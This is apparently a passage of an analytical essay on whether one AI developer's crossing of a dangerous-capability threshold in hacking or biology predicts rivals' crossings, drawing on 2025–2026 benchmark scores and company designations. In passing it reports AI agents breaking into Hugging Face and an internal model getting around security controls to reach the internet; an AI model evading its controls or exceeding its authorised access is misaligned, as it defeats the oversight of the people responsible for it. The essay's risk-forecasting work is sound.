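CyScenarioBench, a test from the security company Irregular, measures whether a model can carry out a multi-stage attack from start to finish. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the scores are comparable between companies (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Mythos Preview scored 29% and GPT-5.5 scored 26%, up from 9% for GPT-5.4. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's older Gemini 3 Pro both scored zero.

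Meta's Muse Spark came out in the same month as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If the threshold had been 25% on this test, OpenAI's model from that month would have been above it and Muse Spark far below. An account of April 2026 that covers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's crossings therefore leaves out the rival that doesn't fit the inference. Still, Meta's result hardly counts against the inference, because Meta was about 6 months behind the trend at the time. In the running example, a rival that far behind B is very unlikely to be above the threshold even after A's crossing, so Meta's failure to cross was expected whether or not the inference is sound.

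### What people said about rivals in April

Some observers immediately drew conclusions about other developers. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, recorded two days after the announcement, Wiblin (2026) thought it was "probably not just Anthropic" that was developing such abilities. AISI wrote that developers were likely to build more models like Mythos. Neither gave a date or a probability, so nobody can score these forecasts, and AISI's would have come true at almost any pace of progress.

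Wiblin's reason was that Anthropic hadn't specifically tried to make Mythos Preview good at hacking. It had mostly made the model smarter and better at programming, and the hacking ability came with that. If so, any company that improves its models' programming should get the same side effect, and more of the surprise belongs to the shared level in the probability model.

The size of the jump in general ability gives some support for this. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads two scores off Anthropic's chart, about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 in early February and about 161 for Mythos Preview in April. Earlier Claude models took roughly six months to gain 8 points. Anthropic also estimated that, counting from Opus 4.6, progress was 4.28 times as fast as before, which *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts to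 the figure in its title. Mythos Preview was therefore between 4 and 7 months ahead of Anthropic's trend in general ability. The estimate depends heavily on a single model, but as the next few paragraphs show, the jump in hacking was about the same size, so it can be explained without a secret hacking method.

Wiblin also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that OpenAI was finding "similar results to Anthropic" with its own coding model. Unlike the rest of the evidence, this remark is a test report on B's run, though a vague one, because Altman could see OpenAI's internal results. Anyone who relied on it was no longer inferring B's capability from A's alone.

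Altman also had a motive for his remark. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent investors a note about its advantage in computing capacity the same week, after Anthropic had announced Mythos. Suppose the head of a company would certainly make such a remark if its model were above the threshold, and would make it half the time otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and B's chance in the running example rises from 33% to about 50%. So even a self-interested remark can shift the estimate more than A's narrow crossing did, because the remark is about B itself.

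The investor note was about capacity for serving more users, and a company can have more chips in total while doing a smaller training run. The note is therefore limited evidence that OpenAI used much more compute for GPT-5.5 than Anthropic used for Mythos Preview. If OpenAI had, observers should have started with a higher estimate for GPT-5.5.

### How far apart the two models were

By May, many people thought GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview, and some concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI looked into this in June by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, using much the same method as for its general index. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

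Epoch AI found two reasons why the models had looked equal. One was that testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version, an internal Anthropic checkpoint, was very close to GPT-5.5, so people who compared the two and saw no difference were right about that version. The version that partner organisations received in April was much stronger.

The other reason is that both models scored near the maximum on many of the available tests. Cybench, for instance, has 40 tasks, so scores of 95% and 98% differ by about one task. Faulty tasks make this worse, since even a perfect model can't solve them. The gap became visible once researchers published harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, in which a model gets a description of a real software flaw and must write code that exploits it.

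Epoch AI had to guess what share of the flaws in ExploitGym allow the full attack. It chose only about 65%, though any figure from 50% upwards gives similar results. It also combined tests that allow one attempt with tests that allow eight or sixteen. One of the clearest differences between the models was on Cooling Tower, AISI's second simulated network, which represents an industrial control system. The newer Mythos Preview took it over in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had done so. Epoch AI couldn't use this result because AISI had published the number of successes but not the average score.

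These figures allow a rough check on the update fraction. With the running example's value of 0.48, a surprise of 7 months at Anthropic means OpenAI should be 3.4 months ahead of the trend, and Epoch AI measured 3. The match is weak evidence, because the running example still gives B's score a standard deviation of 5 months after A's result, so anything from 2 months behind the trend to 8 months ahead would have been unremarkable. The size of the surprise is also debatable, because Anthropic's releases had on average been almost 3 months behind the general trend. If the same was true of hacking, the surprise was nearly 10 months and the prediction for OpenAI is 4.7 months.

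Whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "crossed" therefore depends on where someone puts the threshold. Both models would probably have crossed a threshold set 2 months above the trend. If it were set 5 months above, probably only Mythos Preview would have crossed it, since 5 months is the top of GPT-5.5's interval. The actual test results are mixed in the same way.

| Where the line is | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
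|---|---|---|
| Finishes the 32-step attack at least once | Above (3 of 10; newer version 6 of 10) | Above (1 of 10, later 3 of 10) |
| Finishes it in at least half of its attempts | Newer version above | Below |
| Takes over AISI's second network at least once | Newer version above (3 of 10) | Below |
| Scores 25% on CyScenarioBench | Above (29%) | Above (26%) |
| Scores 28% on CyScenarioBench | Above | Below |

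Several of these differences are small enough to be luck. If two equally good models each made ten attempts and succeeded nine times in total, a model chosen in advance would have at least six of those successes about 18% of the time.

Which skill a threshold measures matters as much as how high it is set. An attacker has to find a flaw before writing an exploit for it, and Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big step in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that several AI tools had already checked, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. The start-up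 AISLE reports that even some small open-weight models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it. Still, if the threshold had been about finding flaws, several companies' models might have crossed it long before April, and the announcement would have reflected a new test result rather than a new capability.

The order is different again under OpenAI's own threshold. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the top two being High and Critical. In February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview, it released the first model it treated as High for hacking. By that standard, OpenAI had already crossed when Anthropic made its announcement, and GPT-5.5 was another model at the same level. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High rather than Critical because the model hadn't produced a complete working attack on well-protected real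 software.

Among later models, the lag between Anthropic and OpenAI is longer if the threshold is higher. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 37% on CyScenarioBench in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27%, and no OpenAI model exceeded 30% until GPT-6 Astra scored 59% in September. The two companies are therefore 16 days apart with a threshold of 25% and almost three months apart with a threshold of 30%. Irregular seems to have reduced the test from eleven scenarios to ten between these results.

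AISI also concludes from its two rounds of testing that results can change between versions of the same model, even without a new release. An early test of B's run may be no better a guide to B's finished model than the test of the early checkpoint was to the Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received.

### The biological designations of 2025

A year earlier, three companies had reached similar-sounding conclusions about biological weapons within about ten weeks. The conclusions were cautious, and none of the companies had demonstrated that its model crossed the threshold.

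Anthropic was first, releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards on 22 May 2025. Its threshold concerned whether a model could help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it hadn't determined that the model had passed the threshold.

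OpenAI followed in July, when it rated ChatGPT Agent High for biology, as MENA TECH reports. In June it had described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached that level. In its 17 July announcement, OpenAI called the rating a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

On 1 August Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and reported that the model had reached an early-warning level for the same group of weapons. Google sets that level below its threshold to have time to respond before a model reaches the threshold. Reaching the early-warning level is a weaker finding than "not ruled out" as the other two companies used the phrase.

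Taken at face value, Anthropic's finding predicted OpenAI's eight weeks later and Google's two weeks after that. OpenAI had probably done much of the work on ChatGPT Agent by late May, since in June it was already saying that its models were close to the threshold. ChatGPT Agent might even seem to be a case where a training run that already existed at the time of Anthropic's finding was later found to have crossed the threshold.

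The findings could also agree without any of the models being dangerous. All three companies relied heavily on written questions about biology, and by 2025 the best models were doing as well as experts on many of them. If the tests became too easy for all three companies' models at about the same time, none of the companies could still rule the ability out, whatever the models could do in a laboratory, and their findings would agree because of a shared error in the tests. Companies also read each other's announcements. Once Anthropic had said it couldn't rule out the risk, a competitor with similar scores would have found it awkward to rule it out.

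More than a year after ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still treats the model as High "precautionarily" and adds that laboratory trials might change the conclusion. Astra was above OpenAI's guideline on three of four tests, two of which OpenAI may drop because models have become too good at them. On one of those two, a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% against a guideline of 80%. OpenAI counts this as above the guideline because Astra refused many questions and would score 90% if every refusal counted as a right answer. That is a sensible way to avoid missing a danger, but it means the crossing on this test is based on an upper limit on what the model might know.

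In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. OpenAI likewise found that Astra was below its Critical level for biology. In September 2026, then, both companies' leading models were past the lower threshold and below the higher one, as far as separately drawn thresholds can be compared. Both reports include a test of predicting how well altered virus shells package their contents, so the models could at least be compared on that.

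### Astra and OpenAI's Critical level

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important real systems and write working exploits for them, without human intervention
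- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone has given it only a general goal.

The company reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing. It tightened security, paused work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and asked governments and safety organisations to test the model.

Twenty-five days later the finding changed from "not ruled out" to "demonstrated". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen the benchmark's flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws in the same browser component, all of which became public between June and August. Astra scored 39% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, but during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments,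 it built a complete attack that broke out of a well-protected browser, and another that took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The drop from 100% to 39% affects what we can infer about other companies. Old software flaws are public, so every developer's training data probably contains them, and a rival's score of 100% on ExploitBench would add little evidence beyond Astra's score.

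Outside testing gave a more mixed result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on 226 challenges involving real, current software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group. Irregular considers Astra a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition requires successful attacks on hardened targets, and its experts did see them. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened". They may also have given the model different amounts of human help, since the definition requires no human intervention, while OpenAI claims only, in its September summary, that nobody has to guide each step. OpenAI is in the best position to judge its own model, and the evidence is far stronger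 than anything from the biology cases. Still, another tester using the same definition could have concluded only that a crossing was "not ruled out".

An outside observer should have updated slightly on 7 August and more on 1 September. With the invented error rates used earlier for the two kinds of finding, B's chance would have risen from 18% to 23% on the first date and to 40% on the second.

OpenAI published no such estimate for anyone else. Neither of the two earlier statements discusses whether another company's model might have reached the same level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which came between them, says only that alignment is a challenge for the whole field. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes Altman as expecting the entire field to coordinate on safety standards, while OpenAI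 "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

OpenAI did draw the inference for its own models. It applied the strictest controls to all work involving Astra or other hacking models, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It attributed the slowdown to both Astra's possible crossing and the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the pause wasn't purely a response to a capability finding. OpenAI had reasoned the same way in late 2025. Its models' score on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months, and it started to prepare for every new model as if it could reach the High level. This approach is roughly what follows from the probability model, since a result is stronger evidence about a developer's own next run than about anyone else's. It also matches the second step of Alaga and Schuett's pausing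 scheme, but doesn't include the third.

Anthropic had a comparable model, Mythos 5.1, at the time. It published its report on the model on 1 September, the same day that OpenAI declared Astra Critical, so Mythos 5.1 must have been finished or nearly finished when OpenAI first raised the alarm. Anthropic calls it its strongest released model at hacking. But Anthropic has no level that corresponds to OpenAI's Critical, and its summary treats hacking separately from the thresholds in its safety policy, so there is no public record of whether Mythos 5.1 crossed such a threshold.

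Both companies ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym on their new models, and these are the closest thing to a shared test. On ExploitGym, noze gives 42.4% for Astra and 30.4% for Fable 5.1, the version of Anthropic's model with stricter safeguards. If those safeguards blocked any of the tasks, the score understates what the model can do. Even if they didn't, the 12-point gap doesn't settle whether Anthropic's model would meet the threshold OpenAI applied to Astra. OpenAI based its decision mainly on what experts saw Astra do to real browsers and operating systems, and nobody has published a matching exercise for Mythos 5.1.

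Anthropic's report comes closest to drawing an inference from other companies' models when it discusses behaviour. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models cause a catastrophe by acting against their instructions from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests. The most prominent was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, but Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents, so Anthropic may have based the change largely on its own models' behaviour.

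### Anthropic's delayed run

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive and said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. The article does not mention a crossing by another developer's model as a reason. It does say that OpenAI had delayed training in September after one of its internal models got around security controls to reach the internet, but that was misbehaviour rather than a threshold crossing.

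The delay therefore isn't evidence for or against the inference. Anthropic still plans to do the run, and observers should base their estimate for it on the new date. If the rest of the field keeps making progress and its methods spread, a run that starts two months late may well produce a more capable model than it would have on time.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. That would leave some time for a dangerous-capability test, but not much, since OpenAI needed 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to concluding that it was.

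### The record so far

The table lists the crossings in date order. For models that their developers announced, the lag runs from one announcement to the other.

| Threshold | First to cross | Next to cross | Lag | Same test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological and similar weapons, not ruled out | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | 8 weeks | No, each company used its own tests and threshold |
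| OpenAI's High level for hacking | OpenAI, February 2026 | No other company uses this level | Unknown | No |
| Finishing AISI's 32-step attack | Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 16 days | Yes |
| Taking over AISI's second network | Anthropic, newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Nobody by June 2026 | At least a month | Yes |
| 30% on CyScenarioBench | Anthropic, Mythos 5, June 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Almost 3 months | Nearly |
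| OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, not ruled out in August 2026 and demonstrated in September | Nobody has published a finding for another company | Unknown | No |

Only the third row is close to a fair test, because it involves an existing run, the same task and the same tester. The fifth probably shows a company catching up with a new model. In the first, the companies used different tests and none of them demonstrated the ability. Three of the rows involve the same two companies and the same skill within five months, so they aren't independent evidence.

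The sample isn't random either. Developers publish crossings more readily than failures to cross, and a second crossing soon after the first is more newsworthy than a rival model that scores far below the threshold. The table also omits open-weight developers, which reach the same hacking scores about 4 to 7 months later.

One fair test can settle little. Someone who accepts the running example gives B's existing run a 33% chance of being above the threshold after A's narrow crossing, while someone who thinks A's result carries no information about B leaves it at 18%. When B's run proves to be above the threshold, the odds of the first view against the second rise by a factor of about 1.9. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 for the first view would take five such successes in a row from unrelated cases, and so far there has been one.
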